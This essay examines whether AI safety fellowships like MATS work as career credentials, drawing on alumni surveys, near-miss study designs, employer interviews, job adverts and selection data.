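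Even a reliable estimate of a fellowship's effect wouldn't isolate the credential's value or show how much the field had gained. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds nothing to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. A credential is especially likely to lead to such placements, because it can move one applicant ahead of another without making either better at research.

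### What alumni say helped them

In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, 32 said the program had improved their research or technical skill. Thirty mentioned a stronger resume, 24 connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 individual support from staff. The resume and the reference are the closest of these to a credential. MATS ranks connections and the resume above skill in its commentary, but skill has the highest count in its table. Skill leads the resume by only two people, so it is best to treat them as equal.

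The 2024 survey had similar results. MATS asked alumni who had got through early job interviews how the programme had helped, and reported that 49% had gained skills, 38% had gained "legible career capital" (achievements that an employer can easily recognise), and 8% said it had contributed nothing to their progress.

Alumni can reliably report some of a fellowship's effects. Someone who got an interview because her mentor introduced her probably knows it. But she doesn't know whether the same employer would have interviewed her without MATS on her CV, and she may never learn why it hired her. She knows even less about the career she would have had without the programme. In 2024, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, and respondents who had no idea might also have answered "possibly".

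Respondents also chose to reply, and they were answering an organisation that had paid them and might help them again. MATS itself recommends treating the 2025 survey as an upper bound. Complaints are a little more believable, since respondents had less reason to invent them. One person thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, and another left feeling they didn't belong in the AI safety community.

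Thomas-Walters points to a different answer from 2024, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That may be true, but people also offer to work unpaid when they expect to gain a lot from it, so the answer is about as consistent with a large effect of the fellowship as with a small one.

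Some firmer evidence suggests that selection matters. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting, from applications alone, which fellows in four cohorts later published. These figures are too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same people it used to build them. Still, the fellows who later published probably differed somewhat from the others before they started, and MATS selects partly on the same characteristics. They would therefore likely have written some of their later papers without the fellowship.

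Earlier cohorts can't serve as a comparison group either, because they have had longer to publish. Among fellows whose latest cohort was the first part of cohort 6, 26 of 42 had published after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 for cohort 9 after about six months.

### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

A better comparison group is the applicants who narrowly missed a place, like the students who just failed the exit exam in Clark and Martorell's study of diplomas. If a programme has 60 places, which applicant ranks 60th and which ranks 61st is close to luck. In the full version of this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot outcomes against application scores and look for a jump at the cutoff.

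Thomas-Walters proposes doing this with old applications. A programme would use its past scores to find the people on either side of the line, then count how many were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Jobs and papers are mostly public, so nobody would have to answer a survey, though the programme would need consent or another lawful basis for using the data. As evidence that the ordering near the line is mostly noise, she cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The change between the first rating and a later one had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale.

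MATS already has a suitable group in the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, whom it could compare with the 126 who received offers. Suppose that about half of all these people end up in the field. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/126 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points either way. If MATS found a gap of 20 points, the true figure could plausibly be anything from 5 to 35. If it found 10, it couldn't rule out that the fellowship did nothing. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at all, the effect would have to be about 22 points. The invented fellowship above, with its 30 points, would probably pass. One that raised people's chances by 10 points would usually look like a failure, although many applicants would happily give up three months for that.

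Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about nine times as many people, or three years of cohorts at the current three a year. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes instead. This would give an answer sooner, but it would be an average that might not be true of any one programme.

Comparing the waiting list with all 126 people who got offers also overstates the effect of MATS, because some of them were a mentor's clear first choice. It would be fairer to compare, within each stream, the last person to get a place with the first person who missed out. If that left 63 people on each side, the margin of error would rise to about 17 points.

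Most streams considered only applicants whose composite score was above a cutoff, but passing it did not guarantee an offer. This makes the fellowship's effect hard to measure by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff. If one in ten of those just above it received an offer, a fellowship effect of 30 points would raise that group's average by 3 points, far too little to detect.

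A more serious problem is that people who miss out on a place often get into a fellowship anyway. When someone turns down an offer, a person on the waiting list may get the place. Others try again, and about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants and 6.2% of the newcomers. Someone good enough for the waiting list could also easily get into LASR Labs or Astra.

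Suppose that everyone offered a place takes it, and that 30% of the waiting list ends up in an equally good fellowship, at MATS or elsewhere. An effect of 30 points would then appear as a gap of only 0.7 × 30 = 21 points. Analysts correct for this by keeping everyone in their original group and dividing the gap by the difference in take-up, here 0.7. This recovers the 30 points but increases the margin of error from 15 points to about 22. Leaving out the people who got in later would bring the selection effect back, because they are probably among the strongest on the list. The unadjusted 21 is also useful, because it estimates what an offer from MATS adds when other fellowships exist.

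Near-miss comparisons also measure the effect only on borderline applicants, who may not matter most. A commenter on the audit who has rated hundreds of applicants for AI safety programmes, including ML4Good's, expects that the top three people in a cohort of 15 will often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A study of the 15th and 16th applicants would miss those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the programme may make most of its difference for borderline applicants. Neither has data on this. Borderline applicants are arguably more useful for judging fellowships as a credential, because an employer is more likely to need outside evidence about them than about the strongest applicants.

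### Near misses in medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, have run competitions like this for decades on a much larger scale. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers every application for these grants from 1980 to 2000, successful or not. Winning one led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) also found about one extra publication from the NIH's standard research grants, worth roughly $1.7 million each. An earlier version of that paper put the increase at about 7%, a smaller percentage because these researchers already published more.

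They suggest that the effects are small partly because a researcher who loses an NIH grant finds money elsewhere, which is the waiting-list problem again. The training awards are more like a fellowship because they support people early in their careers. But a postdoctoral researcher who misses an award already has a doctorate and often a supervisor. A software engineer whom MATS turns down may have no route to a mentor, so a fellowship could well have a larger effect on someone like her. An award could also help someone get hired without making them publish more.

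Getting rejected can change a career. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH research grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. They estimate that narrowly missing out raised the chance of leaving the NIH system for good within a decade by about 12.6 percentage points. But those who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

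Some weaker near-miss scientists may have given up, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed winners, mostly ones with many papers and few highly cited ones, until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The near-miss scientists still did better. Wang and colleagues think rejection may have made those who stayed work harder or taught them something, but couldn't observe either directly.

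If fellowships work similarly, a place would make a borderline applicant more likely to stay in AI safety, but the rejected applicants who stayed anyway would do equally good research. An employer would then have little reason to prefer a former fellow to a near miss who is still in the field three years later. I am more confident about the effect on staying than about the equal quality of research, because the NIH applicants already had years of research training, while a newcomer who misses a fellowship may lack the basic skills it would have taught.

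Even a rise in fellows' output after a fellowship may be due to selection, because promising people tend to improve faster than others. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian medical researchers who won these grants did not increase their output any more than rejected applicants did. Combining this result with similar studies from the US, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, which the analysis attributes to the natural progress of young scientists who were already publishing a lot.

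### Elite colleges

*Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) compared students who had applied to, and been accepted by, similar colleges. Matching students this way helps account for their ambition, which affects where they apply, and for qualities that admissions staff could see but economists can't. The matched students earned about the same whether they went to the more selective college or the less selective one. Most of the apparent advantage of a selective college therefore seemed to come from the students it admitted.

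The working-paper version, Dale and Krueger (1999), qualifies the main result. Students at colleges with higher tuition did earn more, and the payoff to an elite college appeared greater for students from disadvantaged families. Others dispute the main result. *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium* points to a harsh critique by the economist Caroline Hoxby, and *The payoff to school selectivity* (2012), which applied similar methods to MBA programmes, found substantial returns.

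The MBA result is a good reason not to assume that a selective fellowship adds nothing. An MBA resembles a fellowship in that people take both to change careers, and both are partly about whom you meet. The college study also compares one college with another, whereas many rejected fellowship applicants do no fellowship at all. The study is therefore mainly relevant to whether someone with offers from both MATS and a less selective programme should expect MATS to do more for her career. Answering that question would take records of who applied where and who got in. Kairos is building a database of participants and job applicants, with their consent, that might eventually include those records.

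### A lottery among people the mentors want

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) is the closest study to a controlled trial of a fellowship. It evaluates a programme in Poland in which senior women in technology mentor other women one-to-one for four months. Mentors choose their mentees, as at MATS. For the trial, each mentor named two applicants she wanted to work with, and a random draw decided which one she mentored.

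About a year after applying, 52% of the women with a mentor had a technology job, compared with 43% of those whom mentors had picked but who lost the draw, and 19% of those no mentor had picked. Of the 33-point gap between the first and last groups, 9 points were therefore due to the programme and 24 to selection. A programme that compared its participants with the applicants it hadn't picked would have overstated its effect more than threefold.

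The selection share is less certain than this suggests. The percentages leave out women who gave only the year their new job began. The main estimate, from a randomised trial of 151 women with a mentor and 147 without, is an effect of 15 percentage points, plus or minus 11. The programme very probably helped, but even a trial of this size couldn't show whether the benefit was modest or large.

Much of the help seems to have come through contacts. Women with a mentor gained about 53 more LinkedIn connections than the others, and many found jobs while the programme was still running. The effect on employment was about 26 percentage points for those whose mentor had been a manager and close to zero for the rest. Athey and Palikot also tested an online course, costing about $15 a person, in which women built a portfolio of work to show employers. The course added no connections, but it raised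 employment in technology by 11 percentage points. Nearly all of the benefit went to women with under five years' work experience. A portfolio can apparently get people hired without a mentor's help, at least when they have little else to show. If so, a fellow's project would be valuable even to an employer who has never heard of the fellowship.

Poland's technology sector had 250,000 workers in 2021, so it had far more jobs than AI safety. In a small field, one fellow's success is more likely to mean that another applicant misses out, and a trial comparing the two would count both the fellow's gain and the applicant's loss as the programme's effect.

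The Polish design also addresses some of Kidd's objections to randomising admission to MATS. He argued that mentors are volunteers who only want to work with the best people, that the field has too little time to risk a weaker cohort, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. In Poland, 151 of 160 mentors agreed to the draw, and no mentor had to take someone she hadn't chosen. But a mentor who preferred one of her two candidates had a 50% chance of getting the other, which is a real drawback if her first choice is much better than her second. MATS would also still have to wait for results, although it could avoid this by looking at past cohorts.

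A lottery could also separate the effect of the credential from the effect of the program. One commenter on the audit suggested consoling the losers with a certificate saying that they had been selected but were unlucky in the draw. These people would have passed the same selection as the fellows without getting any of the training, research or contacts. If MATS gave the certificate to a random half of the losers, any difference in how the two halves did with employers would be the effect of being able to show that they had been selected.

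## Whether employers take a fellowship in place of a degree

Employers' comments to MATS suggest that they care much more about who supervised a fellow and what that person thinks of her than about whether she finished the fellowship. That would make a fellowship different from a degree, which employers value even when they know nobody involved in it.

### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom the field needs and how it hires. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of AI safety and tried to cover labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviews were about technical research, with fewer about policy. One person did all the interviews and wrote up his overall impressions without counting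 how many people held each view.

The main finding is that employers learn the most about a candidate from having worked with her, or from the strong endorsement of a trusted colleague who has. They learn less from publications, and far less from credentials or interviews.

Employers prefer people who can work with little guidance from the start, usually those with experience, because supervisors are scarce. Many junior researchers want to enter the field, and some organisations have the money to hire them, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. If one of them needs constant help, the others get less attention. A few large organisations had enough supervisors but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

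A fellowship helps here because someone has already supervised the candidate for months. MATS concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it runs a fellowship, interviewed some funders, and ends its report by inviting donations. It also probably knows best the organisations that supply its mentors or hire its fellows, and these employers are the most likely to trust a MATS mentor's opinion. Interviewing employers that had barely heard of MATS would have tested the credential better.

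The findings less flattering to fellowships are easier to believe. Employers complained that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. This is a serious weakness, because employers with few supervisors need independence most. A MATS fellow may be able to work alone, but she has little chance to prove it while she gets regular help from a mentor and a research manager for three months. The extension should provide better evidence because it lasts much longer.

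Fellowships also help less with some jobs. At the labs, safety researchers test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The labs fill most of these product jobs from their own engineering staff, because the work takes years of industry experience and outsiders can't practise it. Policy employers wanted people who know how government works from the inside, and thought a placement in a congressional office or an agency was far more useful than a policy project done in isolation, though this finding rests on only a few interviews.

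MATS had done 31 similar interviews in early 2024. The labs then mainly wanted experienced people who could run many experiments quickly. MATS reasoned that its ten-week programme was too short to train such people from scratch, so much of its value came from finding applicants who were nearly ready. By late 2025 employers still wanted fast experimenters, but they expected AI to take over much of that work within a few years, leaving people to decide what is worth studying. If that happens, a fellow's success in carrying out a mentor's idea will count for less. MATS hasn't formally checked how the 2024 predictions turned out.

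### Standard references and four-week trials

Employers suggested that mentors give every departing fellow a structured evaluation of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

An invented example shows why a more discriminating referee is worth so much. Suppose 30% of applicants are strong. A professor praises 95% of his strong students and 90% of the others, so his praise raises the chance that an applicant is strong only to

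(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31.

A mentor gives her top recommendation to 60% of strong fellows and 10% of the others. Her recommendation raises the chance to

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.72.

An employer has to know that a mentor rarely gives praise to see how much that praise means, so references from well-known safety researchers carry more weight than references from strangers.

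A standard form would make references easier to compare, but some mentors might still judge fellows poorly. The four scores mentors already give MATS fellows overlap heavily, so a new form could easily record one general impression several times. Mentors would also have more reason to be generous if they knew employers would read the scores. A programme could discourage this by publishing how each mentor's scores are distributed, at least for mentors who have supervised enough fellows.

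Some employers wanted four-week trials purely to decide whom to hire. They would give up most of the research to see four or five times as many candidates. The shorter length would allow only about three times as many as a three-month fellowship, so seeing more than that would require supervising more people at once or spending less time on each.

The wish for shorter trials and the complaint that three months is too short may come from employers wanting to learn different things. Four weeks is probably enough to see whether someone writes good code and gets on with the team. It is too short to see whether they can choose a research question, discover that it was a bad one and choose a better one.

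Short trials already exist. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, usually chooses from hiring steps that include a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a paid in-person trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. An older form for prospective applicants mentions trials of one to four weeks. A longer trial at the employer would compete with fellowships as a way into the field, because the employer would no longer need a mentor's opinion.

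### Finishing, the reference and the research

A fellowship works much like a degree only when the employer is impressed that the applicant finished it. The employer may instead be impressed by a recommendation from a mentor they trust, or by the quality of the applicant's research.

There is very little evidence that finishing a fellowship matters in itself. The interviews suggest that the mentor's reference matters instead, and its value depends on who reads it. If two people finish MATS in the same cohort with equally good projects, one may have worked under a researcher whom every safety team knows and the other under someone new to the field. An employer in the field will probably learn more from the first mentor's recommendation, although both fellows can put the same line on their CVs. A bank hiring a machine-learning engineer may not know either mentor, which would put the two fellows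 on equal terms, but it may also not know what MATS is.

Strangers can judge the research more easily, if they have time to read it. Many employers also prefer to test applicants themselves. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), sets a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews based on tasks from the job. It advises applicants to prepare by building evaluations of language models. A fellow who has spent three months building such evaluations should have an advantage in the test because of that training, even if nobody at Apollo cares about the fellowship as a credential.

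The credential could still help her reach the test. A hiring manager with hundreds of applicants has to choose which ones to test, and a familiar programme on a CV may well make the difference. The interviews don't separate this early stage from the final decision, so employers might use the fellowship's name to choose whom to interview and the mentor's opinion to choose whom to hire.

### Nine job adverts

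Job adverts give some idea of what employers ask of applicants they don't know. The nine considered here are a convenience sample. Five come from OpenAI: *Researcher, Alignment*, *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* and *Researcher, Alignment Science*. Two come from other labs, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). The last two are METR's posting for technical staff (2026) and Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*. Only METR's advert describes the employer as a nonprofit. The OpenAI and Apollo adverts are undated, and the others are from March to July 2026.

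| Employer | Post | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience | No number of years |
| OpenAI | Safety Oversight | PhD or other degree | 4+ years in AI safety, 4+ in research engineering |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Mitigations | PhD or other degree | 2+ years in AI safety, 4+ in research engineering |
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | PhD, master's or equivalent experience, all optional | 4+ years in red-teaming, security or related work |
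| OpenAI | Alignment Science | None mentioned | Hands-on work with large models |
| Anthropic | Alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent | Depends on level |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent practical experience | 3 years in software or machine learning |
| METR | Technical staff | None mentioned | No number of years |
| Apollo Research | Science of Scheming | No formal background required | No industry experience required |

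Six of the nine adverts mention a degree and none mentions a fellowship, but none requires a doctorate. In the two adverts where OpenAI offers no alternative to a degree, it asks for a "Ph.D. or other degree", which a bachelor's would satisfy. OpenAI also lists its criteria as signs that someone might thrive in the job, so they may not be strict requirements.

The sample is too small to show that employers never mention fellowships. Even if the nine adverts were a random sample, finding no mentions would be compatible with up to about 28% of all adverts mentioning them, since 0.72⁹ is roughly 0.05. The uncertainty is larger because five of the adverts come from one company. The sample also has no policy jobs.

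Employers could value fellowships without mentioning them in job adverts. Anthropic wants some experience of contributing to empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety research, and a MATS fellow in the empirical track should have both. In its June advert, the company accepts an equivalent combination of education, training and experience in place of a bachelor's degree. In an undated version, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, it asks for the degree "or equivalent experience". The June wording makes it a little easier to argue that a fellowship counts. But Anthropic also tells applicants in both versions that they don't need formal education credentials, so it has little need for a substitute for a degree.

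Experience requirements seem to be a bigger obstacle than degree requirements. In its Frontier Risk Mitigations advert, OpenAI asks for at least two years in AI safety and at least four years of research engineering. Someone who does twelve weeks at MATS and the longest extension has about 15 months in AI safety, and most fellows have less. No fellowship provides four years of research engineering. Extension fellows were already worried about requirements like these in 2024.

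The degree an employer asks for also depends on the post. DeepMind (2026) wanted a senior staff scientist working on Gemini safety to have a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years of work in machine learning and at least one publication. For a research scientist studying loss of control, DeepMind (2026) asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent and two years of engineering. A recent fellow would have very little chance at the first post, even with a doctorate, but might have a chance at the second, though DeepMind also wanted experience in a frontier AI research environment.

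### In place of a doctorate?

Most people who apply to MATS don't have a doctorate. MATS gives the education of applicants to its sixth to ninth cohorts as follows.

| Highest level | Cohort 6 | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Bachelor's | 44% | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Master's | 32% | 34% | 33% | 36% |
| Doctorate | 20% | 24% | 27% | 28% |

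In MATS's figures for these four cohorts, the share of applicants with doctorates rose by eight percentage points and the share with only a bachelor's fell by nine, although its commentary describes a slow shift towards applicants with fewer formal credentials. If people saw fellowships mainly as a way to avoid a doctorate, we might expect fewer applicants to have one. Many people with doctorates seem to want a fellowship as well, perhaps because they are moving into AI safety from another field.

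Of the 63 fellows MATS admitted for winter 2023–24, 10% had a PhD and 28% had one or were studying for one, so most had no doctorate and weren't working towards one. These shares are hard to compare with those for applicants, because the applicant figures come from a later cohort and MATS doesn't say whether they include people still working on a doctorate.

Some fellows without doctorates do get jobs or internships in alignment or control, and the 2024 alumni survey is enough to show this despite its gaps. Of the 72 respondents, 35 had such a position and 20%, about 14 people, had doctorates. Even if all 14 were among the 35, the other 21 had no doctorate, so people without doctorates held at least 60% of the positions.

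The fellowship may not have replaced a doctorate for those 21 people. If most of them applied for posts like Anthropic's or METR's, where the employer doesn't expect a doctorate, they would have been eligible without the fellowship too. A qualification can replace a doctorate only where the employer would otherwise want one. OpenAI asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience for its Alignment post, which is the clearest such case in the sample. Three months of research is hardly equivalent to a PhD, but a fellow who stayed for a year's extension and published good work as first author could reasonably claim equivalent experience.

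A doctorate and a fellowship also tend to provide different evidence. A doctorate gives someone years to show that she can work through a research problem independently, which employers told MATS they often can't see in three months. But AI safety employers may not know her supervisor, and would then give little weight to his praise. A fellow has a short record, but often has a reference from someone the employer knows. For a job that calls for both independence and a good understanding of AI safety, a candidate with both qualifications is therefore likely to be much stronger than a candidate with either alone. For a research engineering job, where the employer mainly wants someone who can code and has worked on a research project, the two qualifications overlap more, and a doctorate may add little to a good fellowship.

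A fellowship can take the place of a doctorate in some junior research and engineering jobs, mostly with employers that don't insist on a doctorate. It is a weaker substitute in senior research posts, where employers want a longer record than any fellowship can give.

An experiment could test this more directly, though nobody seems to have published one. Researchers could ask hiring managers to rate invented CVs that were identical except that some listed a doctorate, some a fellowship, some both and some neither. If adding a fellowship raised the rating less for candidates with a doctorate than for those without one, the two would be substitutes, at least for deciding whom to interview. The managers would have to know that the CVs were invented, because in such a small field they would otherwise try to contact the mentors.

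### In place of a first degree?

There is much less evidence about people without a first degree, because very few apply. MATS received about 4,800 completed applications for cohorts 6 to 9, so the 2% from people without a degree comes to just under 100, some probably from people who applied more than once. Among the winter 2023–24 fellows, 3% had no college education, or about two people. If 2 to 3% of all 631 people who have been through MATS lacked a degree, that would be only 13 to 19 people. In the 2024 alumni survey, the shares with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates add up to 100%, so few if any respondents lacked a degree.

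The careers of a dozen or so MATS fellows without degrees are weak evidence of how employers treat other people without degrees. If all of these fellows got jobs, the reason might be that MATS admits people without degrees only when they are exceptional. If none did, employers might be rejecting them for lacking a degree, or the fellows might be taking longer to find work because they are younger.

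Students usually take fellowships after a first degree or near the end of one. USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, advertised the Anthropic fellowship to recent and soon-to-be graduates, especially students finishing in December. For these students, the fellowship is an alternative to graduate school rather than to a first degree.

Safety organisations sometimes work with people who don't have a degree yet. Cody Rushing, a MATS alumnus, worked on AI control with Redwood Research while he was an undergraduate in computer science. But an employer may treat a student differently from someone who never plans to graduate, because a university has already admitted the student, who will soon have a degree.

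Among the employers in the nine adverts, Apollo is the most open to people without degrees. It welcomes self-taught candidates, as it did in an earlier advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. A fellowship could be especially useful to these candidates, who have fewer other ways to show that they can do research. But Apollo's policy applies equally to self-taught people who have never done a fellowship, so it shows that Apollo doesn't require a degree, not that it accepts a fellowship in place of one.

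Most fellows have the fellowship in addition to a first degree. It is unclear whether employers like Apollo and METR would accept a fellowship in place of a degree. If an employer enforces a degree requirement, a fellowship can't help a candidate who doesn't meet it.

### When the law requires a degree

Immigration rules can require a degree even if the employer doesn't. METR offers to sponsor H-1B visas, the main US work visa for skilled professionals. As a nonprofit, it can avoid the annual lottery that most employers have to enter, but an H-1B worker still normally needs at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field or the equivalent. A foreign applicant could therefore meet every criterion in METR's advert, which mentions no degree, and still be unable to take the job on this visa.

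US regulations allow experience to count towards the equivalent of a degree. Officials generally treat three years of specialised training or work as one year of college, so someone who never went to college needs about twelve years of it to match a four-year degree. If all 15 months of a MATS fellowship and a year's extension counted, they would equal five months of college.

The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no degree requirement, and strong publications from a fellowship could help with an application. But most people fresh from a fellowship would struggle to meet its high standard. A US safety team may therefore want to hire a foreign fellow without a degree but be unable to get her a visa.

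## Whether fellowships keep capable people out

Every selective programme turns people away, and some of them couldn't have done the work. Refusing those people is ordinary filtering. Gatekeeping is control of entry that also shuts out people who could have done it. The case that AI safety fellowships are gatekeepers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Employers favour former fellows.
2. Programmes have far fewer places than there are people who could use one well.
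3. Admission favours people who already have connections in the field.
4. People who don't get in have no other way to show employers what they can do.
5. Therefore the field loses capable people.

The argument depends less on the claim about connections than on whether employers hire only fellows. If they did, even a fair lottery for too few places would keep capable people out, and connections would mainly affect which ones. But if people who miss out can prove themselves some other way, a rejection only delays a capable person's career.

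### What employers ask about

Employers like to hire people whom a trusted colleague has supervised, and a fellowship is one way to get such a supervisor. None of the nine job adverts considered earlier mentioned a fellowship. *New talent is coming to AI safety* covers the less formal side of hiring, drawing on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or match candidates to jobs. Five people on the hiring side described questions about applicants' values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as the events they had attended, the programmes they had done and whether they knew the vocabulary. A former fellow would find these questions easy, but someone with 20 years in government might not, even if she cared a great deal about the problem.

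Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article about the field's hiring, so people with complaints are probably overrepresented. Their backgrounds also included law, healthcare and communications, and hiring for research posts may work differently. The interviews make it plausible that a fellowship helps with some employers, but they don't show that employers shut out people without one.

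### How many capable people miss out

Places are scarce. Żurek (2026) found in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though she hadn't yet published the data. She also expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, which is a lot for a small field. The acceptance rates are low partly because the same people apply to several programmes.

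Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Adding places to these programmes wouldn't help much, because they either can't find enough good applicants or can't recognise them.

When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd, its co-executive director, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. In summer 2026, MATS streams also ranked 63 people who didn't get an offer.

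The regular cut at MATS nearly excluded some applicants whom mentors wanted. In 2026, MATS let 14 applicants who had missed the cut through to the streams because of their outstanding coding scores. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the streams. MATS let through another 118 on the LLM's recommendation, not counting those recommended only to Neel Nanda, and streams ranked 13 of them. The streams hardly saw the other 892 empirical applicants who missed the cut. If mentors would have wanted just one in twenty of these, they missed about 45 people.

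The more often programmes agree about applicants, the fewer capable people rejected by one will be accepted by another. Suppose a capable applicant has a 15% chance at each of six programmes. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all six reject her is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. If all six look at the same thin CV and always make the same decision, the chance is 85%.

Programmes quite often disagree about the same applicant. An applicant writing as yeedrag (2025) described seven applications in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*. Astra, ERA:AI and SPAR accepted yeedrag, but MATS and MARS, a mostly online programme based in Cambridge, did not. ERA:AI was more selective than MATS by yeedrag's estimate, making offers to about 1% of its applicants compared with about 8% at MATS.

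When a student complained in *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, someone who advises large technology companies on AI safety replied that every fellowship had rejected him too, every year for at least five years. He also said that politicians had cited his work in parliament twice in the previous year. If that is accurate, the fellowships repeatedly rejected someone useful, but he still found a career in AI safety.

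### Do connections help?

Applicants to MATS name up to two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the referees for summer 2026 by where they worked. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of everyone else.

This comparison slightly overstates the gap between people with a safety referee and everyone else. MATS collects references at the second stage, so "everyone else" includes 412 people with no referee on record, and streams ranked only three of them. Excluding them leaves the people whose referees all worked elsewhere, whose rate is 8.9%, still less than half the rate for people with a safety referee.

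| Type of referee | Applicants | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% |
| Academic, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% |

The advantage is smaller among empirical applicants who reached the streams. In that group, the share with a safety referee was about 14 percentage points higher among applicants the streams ranked than among the rest. Across the whole round, most of the applicants the streams ranked (140 of 189) had no referee from a safety organisation.

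It may also be fair that having a safety referee helps applicants, because someone who has already worked at a safety organisation is probably better prepared. Fellows' later performance is a rough check. If MATS held connected applicants to a lower standard, they should do worse than other fellows once admitted, but in cohort 9 they did slightly better. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows with a safety referee and 7.31 to the other 54. Among the 59 fellows with complete records, adding referee type to the reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of the ratings. The reviewers had apparently already accounted for whatever could be learned about a fellow from the referee's employer.

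This is only weak evidence that connected applicants get no undue favour. The sample is small, and mentors who favour insiders when choosing fellows may also rate them more highly. By the same check, MATS appears to give too much weight to references from machine-learning academics, since fellows with such a referee had an average rating of 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the others. Either gap could be due to chance.

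Having applied before helps as well. Streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of this difference to the early stages and concludes that the streams don't treat the two groups very differently, but its table suggests otherwise. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. The ratio is smaller than in the whole pool, but the gap in percentage points is larger, and the two groups had nearly the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44). So mentors liked something about returning applicants that the score didn't capture. Returning applicants may have written better essays or spent another year thinking about AI safety, or some mentors may have remembered them.

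The chance to reapply favours people who have another week to spend on an application, but it also means that one refusal isn't final. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who was turned down in earlier rounds, then got twelve interviews and five acceptances, and went elsewhere. The applicant thought the earlier applications had mainly lacked exciting safety research.

### Insiders, outsiders, men and women

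Applicants with a long list of earlier courses and programmes don't do much better than others, which suggests that fellowships are not a closed circle. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of previous involvement each applicant ticked on the form. The count had an AUC of 0.525, meaning that ranked applicants had longer lists than unranked ones only slightly more often than chance. The number of years someone had been involved predicted ranking a little better, with an AUC of 0.597. The count is crude, because somebody who spent a year at a safety organisation can tick the same number of boxes as somebody who took one short course. The result therefore shows that collecting programmes doesn't help much, but leaves open whether serious experience does.

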